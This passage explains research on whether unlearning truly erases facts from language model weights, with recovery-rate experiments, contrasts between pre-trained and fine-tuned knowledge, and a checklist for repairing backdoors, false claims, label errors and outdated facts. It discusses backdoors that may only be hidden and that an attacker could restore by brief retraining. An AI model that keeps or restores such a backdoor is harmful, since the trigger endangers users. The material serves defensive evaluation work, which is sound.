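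Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids teaching the answers. They unlearned a collection of independent facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them (*T*) and tested it on the rest (*V*). Learning that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980, for instance, doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. If the model gets better at *V*, it must have had those facts all along. The measure is

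$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model, after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model, after retraining on } T}$$

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, representation misdirection and training on random wrong answers. For three sets of facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88%. On one of these sets, even unlearning strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge did not prevent recovery.

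One test retrains the model on some of the removed facts and checks whether the others return. It can miss knowledge if the unlearning method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts may then not uncover the others. It also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it doesn't suit skills such as programming.

Another approach is to look inside the network. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared the internal activity of unlearned models with that of retrained ones. In many cases, the unlearned models' outputs passed the usual tests, but their internal activity differed from that of the retrained models by more than the retrained models differed from each other. These differences made the forgotten information easier to recover. The comparison requires several retrained models, so it is practical only for small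 networks or in a rehearsal.

### Late and early learning

Deeb and Roger's fourth set of facts gave a different result. They invented names with random birth years and taught them to the model in a final round of fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. That is roughly the rate expected from guessing, since the questions had four options and a model that had never seen the names reached at most 31.2%. These two methods seem to have removed the birth years from the weights. Representation misdirection did not, and its recovery rate stayed high.

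An earlier version of the paper reported that these facts also came back, but the result changed after Deeb and Roger replaced duplicate names that had different birth years.

Chew and colleagues found a similar contrast in October 2026. They applied NPO with identical settings to real faces and landmarks from pre-training and to invented ones added through fine-tuning. Performance collapsed within the first pass on the invented ones but declined slowly on the real ones. They did not test whether the knowledge would return.

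Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added late in training is easier to remove because fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Chew and colleagues argue that pre-training may tie a fact to much else that the model knows, which would make it harder to remove. Random birthdays also have no connection to other facts, so their isolation may matter as much as when the model learned them. *SoK* (2025) warns that fine-tuned facts can fade through ordinary catastrophic forgetting, which makes unlearning look more effective than it is.

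Knowledge learned late in training can also be hidden rather than removed. Deeb and Roger trained the first half of a network's layers on the birthdays, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of the other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. A repair therefore needs to reach the layers trained on the bad data.

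This affects each kind of bad data differently:

- **Backdoors.** One implanted in late fine-tuning may be removable. One from pre-training, or from a classifier's original training, is probably only hidden unless it stays away after brief retraining.
- **False claims.** The successes on the RESTOR benchmark involved claims that the model had just learned in adapters. Claims from pre-training probably resemble Deeb and Roger's historical dates, so a developer should expect them to be hidden at best.
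- **Label errors.** Neither study tested classifiers with wrong labels. Scattered errors resemble the random birthdays in that the model has to memorize each one separately, but systematic errors don't.
- **Old facts.** Most come from pre-training, often with many repetitions. *Behemoth* cites evidence that facts repeated more often are harder to unlearn and that removing them does more damage. But the model still needs the old answer for questions about the past, so hiding it may be enough if the new answer reliably comes first.

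Hiding is much less acceptable for a backdoor, because an attacker who can retrain a released model may be able to bring it back.

The checklist gives the main measure for each kind of damage, the model to compare with, and the sign that the repair is failing.

| Bad data | Measure | Baseline | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Share of triggered inputs answered correctly, and attack success before and after brief retraining on a few triggered examples | A never-poisoned model given the same retraining | Attack success jumps back, or the trigger now leads to a different wrong answer |
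| False claim | Share of questions answered truthfully, in new wordings, after follow-up questions and in the compressed model | A copy from before the claim, or a model trained without it | The claim returns when the user asks "Are you sure?", or the model refuses or invents another answer |
| Label error | Accuracy on new, correctly labelled examples of the affected categories, and on the mislabelled training examples judged by their true labels | A model retrained without the errors | Error on the forget set is far above the retrained model's, or accuracy falls in other categories |
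| Old fact | Current answer to undated questions and old answer to dated ones, in several wordings and in the compressed model | The unrepaired model with the current answer in its prompt | The old answer returns in a reversed or differently tokenized question, or the model gives the new answer about the past |
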